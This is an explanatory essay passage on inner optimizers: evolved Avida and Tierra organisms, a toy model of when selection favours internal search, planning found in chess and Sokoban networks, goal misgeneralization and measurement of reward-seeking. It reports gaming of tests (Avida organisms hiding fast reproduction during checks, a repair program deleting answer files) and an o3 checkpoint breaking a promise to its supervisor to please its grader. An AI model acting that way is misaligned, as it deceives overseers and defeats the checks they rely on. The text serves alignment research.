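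### Counting steps and programming machines

A clear case of memory comes from Avida. Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, put each organism alone on a winding path of food. It could sense only the cell it stood on, which sometimes held a signal to turn. Following the path sped up its processor, and stepping off it reduced this speed bonus.

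One of the 50 populations evolved a way to count steps. On paths that turned right, its organisms went to the end and turned back without stepping off, although they had no way to sense where the path ended. Grabowski and colleagues read the program instruction by instruction and found a loop that added 1 to a stored number at each step and stopped at 128. The 128 came from an instruction that reads its own position in the genome. An insertion earlier in the program had moved that instruction to position 128, a number that happened to suit the paths in the experiment.

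The team then replaced the loop's 16 instructions one at a time with a blank one, and found that the organism needed 14 of them on at least one kind of path. When they lengthened a familiar right-turning path, though, the organism turned back too soon. On a longer unfamiliar path, it never left the loop and failed to reproduce. It could remember how far it had come, but the distance at which to turn back was fixed in its genome.

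The agents in *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) have many more abilities. Their neural networks have memory, and they can send messages, alter the land and program robots. An agent rewrites a robot's program by sending it a message. The robots do not evolve or need energy. To show what was possible, Lu and colleagues programmed robots by hand to fertilize land, patrol a line and push agents along. They also designed an arrangement of robots that could carry out any computation, given an unlimited world.

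The agents evolved far simpler behavior. With 128 agents and 32 robots, over 65,536 time steps, the agents reshaped the land into diagonal stripes and travelled along them. The robots moved along the same stripes and made them more fertile. Energy use rose sharply, then declined when the stripes broke down. The agents' actions also became gradually more sensitive to messages, but in runs with 256 agents this sensitivity stayed near zero.

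Lu and colleagues describe these results as rudimentary agriculture, tool use and communication. The evidence for tool use is mainly that agents and robots did related things in the same place at the same time. Running a version in which agents could not program the robots would test this properly, and the team suggests disabling parts of the world in future work. They also warn that results vary wildly with the starting conditions. An agent's network never changes during its life, but its memory could in principle support learning, though Lu and colleagues report no test of this.

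### Learning within a lifetime

To test for learning, an experimenter has to present something that an organism cannot inherit. Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, did this with another trail-following task in Avida. The signals for "left" and "right" were numbers that the program drew at random for each new organism. Three of the strategies that evolved could take an organism all the way along the trail:

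- **Error recovery.** The organism turns the same way at every turn signal. If this takes it off the trail, it steps back and tries the other way. It never improves, and scores about 80 per cent of the maximum.
- **Imprinting.** Early in life, the organism stores a link between a signal and a turn, and it relies on that link from then on. It scores 97 to 99 per cent, but cannot adjust if the signals change.
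- **Relearning.** The organism replaces the link whenever it proves wrong.

In the first experiment, 54 of 200 populations produced organisms that could finish the trail. Of these, 42 used error recovery, 11 used imprinting and one used a mixture. All 54 came from the three settings where the first turns were predictable. In the fourth setting, the first turns were random and no organism got past the first one, although learning would have been just as useful there. Pontes and colleagues concluded that organisms first need some regularity that lets them evolve fixed ways of moving, sensing and returning to the trail.

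A second experiment swapped the two signals near the end of the trail. Some ability to relearn evolved in 18 of 900 populations. In ten of them, organisms could cope with any number of swaps, though their ancestors had never experienced more than one in a lifetime.

Learning did not always evolve, but when it did, it appeared suddenly. In one lineage, a program could already recover from errors, and a single mutation made it store the current signal afterwards. This raised the average score from 81 to 98 per cent. The code for storing a signal had been in the genome for many generations without affecting the score. EQU evolved in a similar way, with most of the necessary code in place before the last mutation.

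Pontes and colleagues point out that learning was rare because error recovery already worked well enough to leave little to gain, and because longer programs run more slowly and break more easily. Lack of memory was not the obstacle, since learning evolved about as often when they cut each organism's memory from 26 numbers to 2.

Simple memory can look like learning if a test is poorly designed. Lehman and colleagues describe neural networks that seemed to learn which foods were poisonous, although they ignored most of what they sensed. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network only had to remember its last result and do the opposite. Randomizing the order removed this shortcut.

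Avida's learners could not sense their scores, so they needed another signal that they had made a mistake. They recoiled from empty cells, and later avoided the turn that had led to one. Pontes and colleagues call this an intrinsic value system, but the values were implicit in the code and had no separate module. *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior* (Williams, 2019) describes a 1991 experiment in which David Ackley and Michael Littman gave the values their own network. Each agent inherited one network that evaluated its situation and another that chose its actions. During the agent's life, the second network learned to choose actions that led to situations the first evaluated highly.

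That comes closer to an inner objective than anything in Avida. But Ackley and Littman supplied the two networks and the learning procedure themselves, and their agents improved by trial and error, without comparing possible outcomes before acting. An inner objective may differ from the standard that selects it. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) cites a search by Singh and colleagues over possible reward functions, in which the reward that worked could differ from the fitness function.

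### Polyworld's neural networks

Learning is also built into Polyworld, which Larry Yaeger introduced in 1994. Its agents see a coloured landscape and have neural networks whose layout evolves. The connections start with random strengths and change throughout life, according to how active the units at each end are. Agents eat, fight and mate, and their genes spread only through survival and reproduction. The first agents already tend to approach green, the colour of food, and avoid red, the colour of attackers.

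The behaviour that evolved depended heavily on the rules. Where the world wrapped round and food was plentiful, agents ran straight ahead, eating and mating constantly. Where the edges were fatal, they spun in tight circles. When parents did not have to give energy to their children, agents barely moved and lived by eating one another. Later populations foraged, fled, fought back and moved in swarms. These behaviours did not necessarily require learning. Comparing normal agents with ones whose connections could not change would show how much learning contributed.

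Williams describes an experiment in which Yaeger and colleagues paired each of ten runs with a neutral run, where chance decided which agents bred and died. They measured complexity by how far a network's units act together while still behaving differently from one another. Complexity rose faster under selection for about 4,000 time steps, then levelled off. The neutral runs overtook the selected ones at about 7,000 steps and stayed ahead until the runs ended at 30,000, although their agents never behaved adaptively. Selection apparently preserved networks once they were good enough, while random change went on adding complexity. As in Genesis, where networks grew without any change in behaviour, agents with more complex networks were not necessarily more competent.

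### Defeating the designer without a goal

An evolved system can defeat its designer's purpose without having any purpose of its own. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, scoring them on their average speed over ten seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like movement. The creatures became tall and rigid, and scored well by falling over. Lehman and colleagues collected many such cases:

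- A system that evolves repairs to faulty programs had to fix one that sorted lists. It made the program return an empty list, which the tests accepted because nothing in it was out of order.
- In another experiment with that system, a program deleted the files containing the correct answers. With the files gone, the scoring code gave perfect marks to that program and its rivals.
- Charles Ofria wanted to stop Avida organisms from evolving faster reproduction. Ofria tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that recognized the test's unchanging inputs and stopped reproducing while it lasted. When Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved that performed the tasks speeding up their reproduction only some of the time, so that some of them slipped through.

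A rule as simple as "stop if these numbers appear" would be enough to make the organisms in the last case look deceptive, and selection would favour it even if no organism represented the test or its purpose. The programs in the Z80 soup that detected their tests worked in much the same way. In all these cases the fault lay in the score or the test. The maze agent that learns to seek red objects instead of doors is different, because its score is sound but it has acquired the wrong goal.

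Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection gives no estimate of how often evolution exploits a score. The stories do show that bad behaviour under test, even when it looks cunning, is weak evidence of an inner objective.

### Has anyone found planning?

No organism in these experiments is known to plan. The evidence for Avida is fairly direct. Pontes and colleagues examined the behaviour of organisms from more than 300 of their 1,100 populations, and all of them used one of five strategies or a mixture. None of the five involves comparing outcomes. Pontes's and Grabowski's teams also took selected programs apart and found counters, stored signals and rules for reacting to them. The trails provided little information to plan with, because an organism could sense nothing beyond its own cell.

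Nobody appears to have looked for search inside the evolved neural networks. Williams measured their structure and how information moved through them, Lu and colleagues measured how strongly actions depended on messages, and Bejjani and colleagues recorded what agents did. None of these measurements can distinguish an agent that plans from one that has many good reactions. The networks in Bejjani and colleagues' worlds have no memory, so they cannot carry a plan from one time step to the next, though they might in principle compare a few options within a single step. The networks in JaxLife and Polyworld can retain information, so planning is more of a possibility there.

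Researchers have found planning in some trained networks, so methods for detecting it exist. A simpler first test would be to block a route that evolved agents habitually use and open two others, one much better than the other. If an agent immediately took the better route in a layout unlike any its ancestors had met, its internal workings would be worth examining for planning.

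## When selection favours an inner optimizer

In the worlds described so far, nobody has found an organism that plans. Whether that is surprising depends on when selection should produce planners, which Hubinger and colleagues tried to work out in 2019. They worked from theory instead of examples because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than any that existed then. They also thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one.

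### Searching in advance or on the spot

There are usually far more ways to do a task badly than to do it well, so some process has to rule out the bad ones. Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits. Each bit halves the number of options left, so picking one out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. They suggest that reaching any given standard of performance requires some minimum number of bits. The base optimizer can supply them in advance by selecting a well-tuned heuristic policy, or the selected program can supply some of them itself by searching for a good action once it sees its situation.

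Preparing a network's responses in advance often makes sense, because developers typically spend much more computation on training a network than on running it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore thought that most networks of the time were collections of tuned heuristics. Board games were an exception, because most positions in the middle of a chess game are new and a player can't rely on stored answers. The best programs for chess, Go and shogi used a search procedure that programmers had built in. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without one would plausibly have to learn something similar to play well.

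Search does better in varied worlds because it only has to find an action for the case at hand, while a heuristic has to work in every case the organism might meet. Search can also handle an unfamiliar case immediately, whereas the base optimizer can correct a bad heuristic only after it fails. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) applies the same reasoning to any flexible model that learns by gradient descent, including one that only predicts the next word.

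### What variety is worth

Hubinger and colleagues turned the argument into a small model, in which the base optimizer settles on

x* = arg max [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

where "arg max" means the value of x that makes the expression in brackets largest. The symbols are:

- N is the number of different situations, or instances, in the environment. The model assumes that each one needs a completely different policy.
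- P is the base optimizer's total budget in bits, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the number of bits the selected program supplies by its own search in each instance.
- f(x) is what it costs the base optimizer, in bits, to produce a program capable of that much search.

The base optimizer uses f(x) of its P bits to produce the inner search, and it has to divide the remaining P − f(x) bits among N instances to tune heuristics for them. The program, however, can apply all of its inner search to each instance.

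For example, if f(x) = 10x² and P = 10,000, the expression peaks where its slope, 1 − 20x/N, is zero, which is at x = N/20. But the base optimizer can't use more than P, so 10x² cannot exceed 10,000 and x cannot exceed about 31.6.

| Instances, N | Best x | Tuning per instance | Total bits per instance | Total without inner search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 499.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 200 | 10 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
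| 2,000 | about 31.6 | 0 | about 31.6 | 5 |

In the last row, the unrestricted peak would be at x = 100, which would cost 100,000 bits, ten times the budget.

With 20 instances, inner search adds little. With 2,000, it makes the total about six times larger. An extra bit of inner search is worth adding as long as it takes fewer than N bits away from tuning, because it helps in all N instances. Variety therefore creates the incentive for inner search, and P only limits how much is possible. Quadrupling P would double that limit to about 63 bits but would leave the best x in the first two rows unchanged.

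The totals also fall as variety rises. A program that relies on search in a varied world can do worse in each instance than a simple program does in a narrow one, so under this model, high performance alone is not a reason to expect an inner optimizer.

Under this cost function, the first bit of search requires only 10 bits, but a real search procedure might do nothing useful until most of it is in place. Suppose that any inner search requires an extra 2,000 bits. With fewer than about 283 instances, the best choice is no search. Just above that number, the best x jumps from zero to about 14. Selection could therefore favour no inner search for a long time as a world becomes steadily more varied, and then suddenly favour a lot of it.

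Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. Heuristics can carry over from one instance to another, since two rough stretches of ground do not need completely different ways of walking. The more they carry over, the weaker the case for search. N also depends on how finely one divides up the world. And the model assumes that the effort needed to build a search procedure does not depend on N, on the grounds that search works in much the same way everywhere.

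That last assumption may underestimate the effect of variety. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified network that must learn a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it). When the training tasks overlapped, the network first learned what they shared, then what was specific to each, and it finished learning sooner than with a single task. If inner search behaves similarly, variety would make it easier to acquire as well as more useful.

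### Variety favours whatever transfers

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion in a different way, using a more recent toy model of when reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking, the habit of reasoning about how to get reward and acting on the result. In each training environment, reward-seeking competes with a local skill that earns reward without reasoning about it. Whichever approach the system uses more improves faster, and practice in one environment carries over to similar ones.

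In simulations, reward-seeking that started out rare could still take over if there were enough environments, provided it brought some advantage on average and carried over at least as well as the local skills. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments it needed. The model has no fixed budget to divide; variety matters because reward-seeking, as a general habit, is practised in every environment.

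The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that improving the local skill does not help with reward-seeking, and readers of the post pointed out that it includes no penalty for the extra reasoning. One reader noted that arithmetic transfers well between environments but has nothing to do with seeking reward. This objection applies to the original theory too. Variety favours whatever works in many situations, which could be general skills or well-chosen heuristics instead of a search with an objective.

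Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a way to measure the training pressures that make particular traits more common. These measurements could show which general strategies selection favours.

### What the base optimizer can find

Even with an incentive for search, the base optimizer still has to find the search procedure. Evolution and gradient descent both work by small changes. Hubinger and colleagues call a program reachable if a series of such changes leads to it while performance rises, at least roughly. A planner needs some way to generate options, predict their results and compare them, and it may gain little until all of these work together. The EQU experiment in Avida showed how much intermediate gains can matter. No population evolved EQU when Lenski and colleagues withdrew the rewards for simpler operations.

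The encoding may also rule out search. A table that lists a separate response for every input can never be an optimizer, however long the base optimizer runs. Bedau and Seymour's foraging agents followed such tables, so they could not have evolved to plan, however varied their food supply. Larger networks, and designs that can reuse earlier results, allow more kinds of algorithm.

A bias towards simple programs may favour search, because a search procedure can be a compact substitute for a long list of responses. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a strong enough bias could produce a general maze-solver even when training includes only one maze. Pressure for speed favours the list instead, because looking up a stored response is faster than comparing alternatives. Tierra applies both pressures, since short genomes take less time to copy and every instruction an organism executes while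 searching delays its offspring.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the argument from simplicity. A standard network performs the same number of calculations for every input, whether or not it searches, and training does not directly reward a short description of what it does. A search procedure that is short in ordinary code may need a large part of a network. In a related discussion, *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, one reader expected networks to learn many heuristics and a more efficient search that uses them. On this view, search is a matter of degree, and a network that compares three promising moves is somewhere between a reflex and a full planner.

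Memory at run time also helps, because the program can store partial results and spread a calculation over many steps. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained networks with memory to forage in varied arenas that a program generated. The agents learned to remember patches of food, and the team also reports implicit planning, although the agents had no built-in planner. This fits the theory, but a proper test would compare these agents with others trained with less variety or without memory.

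Designers can also make an inner optimizer less likely by keeping each system's tasks narrow, or by building in a search procedure so that a learned one would add less. Having to predict people may make an inner optimizer more likely. People often act as optimizers, and a system that can reason about their choices might reuse the same mechanisms to make its own. Language models have to predict people throughout their training, which organisms in Tierra and Avida never do.

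### Why the inner objective may differ

The conditions that favour an inner optimizer may also favour one whose objective differs from the standard it was selected by. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would avoid stubbing its toe only after working out that an injury now might slightly reduce its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain doesn't need that calculation. Hubinger and colleagues describe proxies like this dislike of pain as work that the base optimizer, here evolution, has already done. A good proxy saves more work in a more complex environment, as long as it stays reliably linked to success.

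Pressure for speed therefore makes inner search less likely to arise, but if inner search arises anyway, the same pressure favours proxies that are quick to evaluate.

Proxy objectives may also emerge first because an optimizer needs fewer parts to pursue them. To pursue a proxy, it needs a model of how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the base optimizer's standard, it would also need a model of how the proxy affects that standard, and this second model would be of little use until the rest of the optimizer worked. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that a system may become good at pursuing proxies before its objective moves closer to the intended one, if it ever does.

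### Applying the conditions to Tierra, Avida and POET

None of these worlds meets all the conditions:

| Condition | Tierra | Avida | POET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety facing one organism | Low: it always has to copy itself, though its neighbours differ | Low for logic tasks, higher on trails with different signals for each organism | Low: an agent trains on one course at a time |
| Path to inner search | Random mutations that must survive competition in copying | Random mutations, with rewards for any simpler tasks on the designer's list | Many small training steps, and transfer between courses |
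| Range of algorithms | Wide: programs can loop and branch | Wide: programs can loop and branch | Narrower: a small network of fixed size |
| Pressure for short or fast programs | Strong with equal turns; extra steps delay copying even in size-neutral runs | Strong, unless the extra code earns a reward | No reward for using less computation |
| Memory at run time | A little | Yes | None in the original walker |
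| Theory's prediction | Efficient copying, no planning | Mostly fixed routines, with some learning on the trails | Specialists with good reflexes |

These predictions match what researchers found, but they are easy to make now that the results are known. Each world also falls short on several conditions at once, so we can't tell from the absence of planners which condition matters. Their absence is equally consistent with the theory that selection never favours inner search.

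Avida's trails are a better test because the turn signals differed for each organism, so it helped an organism to work out the right response at run time. But Pontes and colleagues found that learning evolved only where the first turns were predictable. Where they were random, learning would still have helped, but evolution had no path to it.

Most of the successful populations used error recovery instead. This is a kind of search, but it happens on the trail rather than inside the organism, and it left little selection pressure for anything more elaborate.

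POET spreads its variety of environments across a population, so each agent trains on about one environment at a time, and N in the model is close to 1. A system like ACCEL, which trains one agent on many levels, creates a stronger incentive for inner search, even though POET produces a greater range of specialists.

A direct test would be to train copies of one walker with memory on 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 courses, with the same total training for each copy, and then look for search inside the networks. If search did not become more common as the number of courses grew, even with a large training budget, that would be evidence against the theory.

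### Evolution compared with gradient descent

These results come from evolution, but most AI systems learn by gradient descent, which could be better or worse at producing inner optimizers. According to *genes did misalignment first*, though, Oly Sourbut has worked out conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent give the same outputs from the same inputs. POET's training method falls somewhere between the two, since it combines random changes with directed steps.

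Gradient descent may favour inner optimizers less than natural evolution does. In evolution, a random mutation succeeds or fails according to its effects over whole lifetimes, which favours structures with many uses, such as a brain that can learn. Gradient descent instead calculates how to change every weight to reduce the error on each example in a batch, then averages those changes and applies them together. The resulting update only has to improve the answers to that batch, so training could accumulate many narrow fixes. Averaging weakens this argument, though, because changes that help with only one example tend to cancel out, while changes that help with many add up.

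A structure that can learn within a lifetime is also very valuable when the outer search is slow. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, notes that the animals of one generation collectively take many billions of learning steps, lose everything they have learned when they die, and leave only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden jump in an AI system's abilities.) In *natural selection vs gradient descent*, Steven Byrnes likewise describes evolution as mostly designing a within-lifetime learning algorithm. In AI training, gradient descent takes the many small steps itself and keeps the results, so another learner inside the network is less useful.

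Most digital organisms don't have this reason to become learners either. Tierra's ancestor executes only 839 instructions before its first offspring is ready. An organism that used a few thousand instructions to compare its options would have far fewer descendants than its neighbours.

*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished reply to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that genes are much better suited than weights to encoding an optimizer, which has to generate and evaluate one candidate after another. A gene can help build a neuron that fires repeatedly throughout life. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses each weight only once each time it processes its input. It therefore needs separate weights for each repetition of a search step, so even a procedure that is short in ordinary code may require many weights.

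The post's author briefly gave up this argument after learning that small transformers can run something like gradient descent internally, but returned to it because that result came from a simplified network and a very particular kind of problem. A more practical objection is that a language model reasoning in writing runs thousands of times in a row, reading its own earlier words each time. It can use the same weights to propose and check one idea after another, with the text as its memory. The author accepts that models run in loops like this, but distinguishes these loops from a search hidden within a single pass.

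Natural evolution has to specify a brain indirectly, through DNA. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel, and think it favours compact rules such as a general search procedure. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so it has no such funnel. Neither do Tierra and Avida, where the genome is the program. Geb is closer to biology in this respect, because its genes guide the growth of a neural network.

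However, gradient descent usually has a steadier target than evolution does. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* points out that evolution has no explicit objective, and that what it favours can change with the environment and even cycle. Nolfi and Floreano's predators and prey, for example, repeatedly returned to strategies they had abandoned. With such cycles, some of the toy model's budget would go on tuning that later generations undo. But changing opponents also add variety, which might increase selection for organisms that adapt during their own lives.

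Gradient descent can build structures whose parts are useless on their own, which is the main reply to the claim that it favours inner optimizers less than evolution does. Suppose a structure has two parts with strengths a and b, and improves performance by a × b. If mutation can only add one complete part at a time, the first part brings no benefit, and selection will tend to remove it if it lowers fitness at all. Gradient descent can start with weak versions of both. If a and b are both 0.01, a slight increase in either helps a little, so the two grow together.

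The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of parts rises. If performance depends on the product of all the parts, and each starts at 0.01 and grows in proportion to the benefit of strengthening it, the time to reach full strength is:

| Number of parts | Initial growth rate of each part | Time for all parts to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | about 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 99 |
| 5 | 0.00000001 | about 333,000 |

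Gradient descent can therefore have as much trouble as evolution producing a structure that needs many parts at once. Evolution is also less restricted than the two-part example suggests. Random drift can preserve a useless part for a while, and one mutation can affect several parts. On the path to EQU, Avida's organisms survived a change that more than halved their fitness. Both methods do much better when the parts are already useful for something else, as most of the code for EQU was. For instance, a network that has learned to predict what happens next already has one of the parts a planner needs.

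## Search, planning and goals found inside trained networks

Researchers have looked inside networks trained by gradient descent and found several of the parts an inner optimizer would need. Some networks learn a new task from examples in their input, some search over future moves, and some pursue a different goal from the one their designers intended. Evidence that a network does one of these things is not evidence that it does the others.

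### Learning from examples in the input

A language model that reads a few English words with their French translations can usually translate the next word in the list. Its weights stay the same, so any learning happens while it processes the input. This is called in-context learning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a 2022 paper, proposed that a transformer can learn this way by running gradient descent internally.

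The simplest case is fitting a straight line. The input contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), followed by a new number x_q whose partner the network must predict. Suppose the prediction has the form y = wx, starting from w = 0. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size η, gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the new number is then

w x_q = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ x_q)

Transformers combine information from different positions in their input using an operation called attention, which can calculate exactly this sum. For each earlier position, attention multiplies that position's "key" by the current position's "query" and uses the result to weight the earlier position's "value". If xᵢ is the key, x_q the query and yᵢ the value, one simplified attention layer performs one step of gradient descent, and further layers can perform more steps.

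For example, take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new number 3 and a step size of 0.1. The right answer is 6:

| Steps taken | w | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports that training does produce this arrangement, but the networks used only a simplified, linear form of attention. According to the paper, the findings are likely to explain a limited part of in-context learning, and gradient descent may be one of many methods that transformers use.

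*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the idea to networks that predict the next item in a sequence. It hypothesizes that such a network builds a temporary model of the sequence it is given and improves that model as each item arrives. Training would produce this inner learning rule without a programmer writing it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, cites a proof that a transformer can imitate the training of a small neural network by gradient descent, using two of its own layers for each step. The review considers the evidence overwhelming for simple tasks like line-fitting but finds very little research on harder ones. It also calls for better ways to tell inner optimization from other kinds of in-context learning.

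The line-fitting network is a mesa-optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it improves w according to an internal objective. That objective is only the prediction error on examples already in the input. The network takes no actions and needs no model of what an action would lead to, so this optimizer is not much of an agent.

### Agents that adapt within an episode

An agent often has to act to get the examples it learns from. Google DeepMind studied this in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world where a program generates landscapes, objects and goals. In 2021 it trained agents there on about 700,000 different games, and they could also play many games they had not seen in training.

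A second generation of agents, called AdA, had to discover some of the rules. In one kind of task, two objects turn into a third when they touch, but the agent doesn't know which two. It gets several attempts at the same task and remembers the earlier ones, while its weights stay fixed. DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that AdA experimented in its first attempts, applied what it had learned to later ones, and improved on unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as people did.

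AdA adapted better with a larger network, a longer memory or a richer range of training tasks. The benefit of a richer range is what we would expect if variety makes run-time search worth having, as in Hubinger and colleagues' model with N instances. AdA's scores are evidence that it learns within its lifetime, but we can't tell from them whether it compares the likely results of several actions before choosing.

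### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search procedure. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone, which proposes a move without any outside search. They used tactical puzzles with a single best line of play that is hard to find without considering later moves. They had three lines of evidence that the network looks ahead:

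- **Patching.** The team replaced the network's internal activity at one square with activity from a run on a slightly different position. The answer suffered unusually badly when the square was one that a later move in the solution would use.
- **Attention heads.** Some of the units that move information around the board carried it from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones, and the other way.
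- **A probe.** A probe is a simple program that learns to read a particular fact from a network's activity. One probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy, on puzzles where the network found the single best line.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the patching is the stronger evidence. Look-ahead was especially likely in these puzzles, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

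A mesa-optimizer has to compare options, so a network that only followed one line of play a few moves ahead would not qualify. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network analyzes several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The depth of this look-ahead varied a lot from one position to another.

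In some puzzles, the network's middle layers favour the correct move, but its final layer favours another. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these "forgotten" puzzles to see whether look-ahead had failed or something had overridden it. It concluded that learned priors, the network's general preferences about moves, override the look-ahead. Finding a search procedure inside a network is therefore not enough to show that the search controls what the network does.

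Leela's training was also unusually favourable to look-ahead, because the network learns to predict the moves that the full program rates highest after searching.

### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A network with a design called DRC learned the game by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no built-in planner and no examples of planning. It has three layers that run three times for every move, and the result carries over to the next move.

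The first evidence of planning came from behaviour. The network learned from relatively little data and coped with levels with more boxes. It also solved 4.7 per cent more levels when the experimenters showed it the opening position ten times before letting it move. The extra time would not have helped an agent with only fixed responses.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes probes trained to read the network's plan from its internal activity. For each square of the grid, the probes predict which way the agent or a box will later move from it. On levels too hard for an agent that simply takes the most promising next step, they could predict moves about 50 steps ahead. When the researchers edited the internal activity to represent a different plan, the network's behaviour changed to match, so the network was using the plan.

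The same study found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it time to improve its plan before it touches a box. Training encouraged this because the penalty for a few extra steps was small compared with the reward for solving the level.

The most detailed account so far is *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which works out much of the planning algorithm from the network's weights. Groups of units called path channels each represent movement in one direction. Other parts of the network extend a path square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Where paths compete, the strength of their activity determines which survives. This resembles a standard method that searches from both ends of a problem, but the network handles each box separately instead of considering the whole board at once.

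This network probably fits the definition of a mesa-optimizer as well as anything researchers have reverse-engineered. It generates options, scores them and drops the worse ones. As far as anyone has reported, it uses this search for what its designers wanted, getting the boxes onto the targets.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

In the maze example from 2019, nobody could tell from an agent's training whether it had learned to seek doors or red objects. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues described a real case, in which an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the end and often ignored the coin. This is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but the intended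 goal does not.

The coin agent did not need an internal search, because a set of fixed responses could make it keep going right and jump over things. The same kind of error also occurs in systems that have no goals. For example, in 2018 Zech and colleagues reported that a program for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognize which hospital took the X-ray.

Designers can usually correct such an error by varying the training, for instance by putting the coin in different places. This may not work if the system has learned to seek high marks from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Training reinforces whatever the grader scores highly, so it doesn't discourage this habit.

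### Does a model follow its grader?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that follows its developers' wishes and one that follows the grader's rewards will act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs in which the developers' wishes and the grader's rewards conflicted.

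They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world where the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. A second copy read about a world with the preferences reversed. Both copies then wrote code. If R is the share of programs that mainly use double quotation marks, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader prefers double, users single) − logit R(grader prefers single, users double)

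where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)), also called the log-odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents had to describe both parties, because models that read only about one assumed that the others agreed with it. The team did not put the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognize that as a test.

As a check, they trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

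They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law as training went on. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less, so the trend is unlikely to come simply from later versions absorbing the documents better. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

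Another test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The log-odds gaps here follow from the reported rates:

| Stage of training | Broke its promise: grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
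| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87 per cent is close to the rate at which the late version broke its promise before reading any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It mostly stopped lying when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task. In one transcript, which the team picked as an illustration, the late version recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, worked out that an honest answer would fail the tests, and decided to make the promise and break it.

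Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests were also more sensitive to the grader. On one style choice, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the average shift rose less, from 2 points to 15.

Some evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of graders during training tasks, and the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. This shows that the model was using the representation, just as the edits to the Sokoban network's plan showed that the network was using its plan.

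None of this establishes such a model's ultimate goal. The definition deliberately includes both models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least as plausible as a desire for reward itself, and that they carry different risks.

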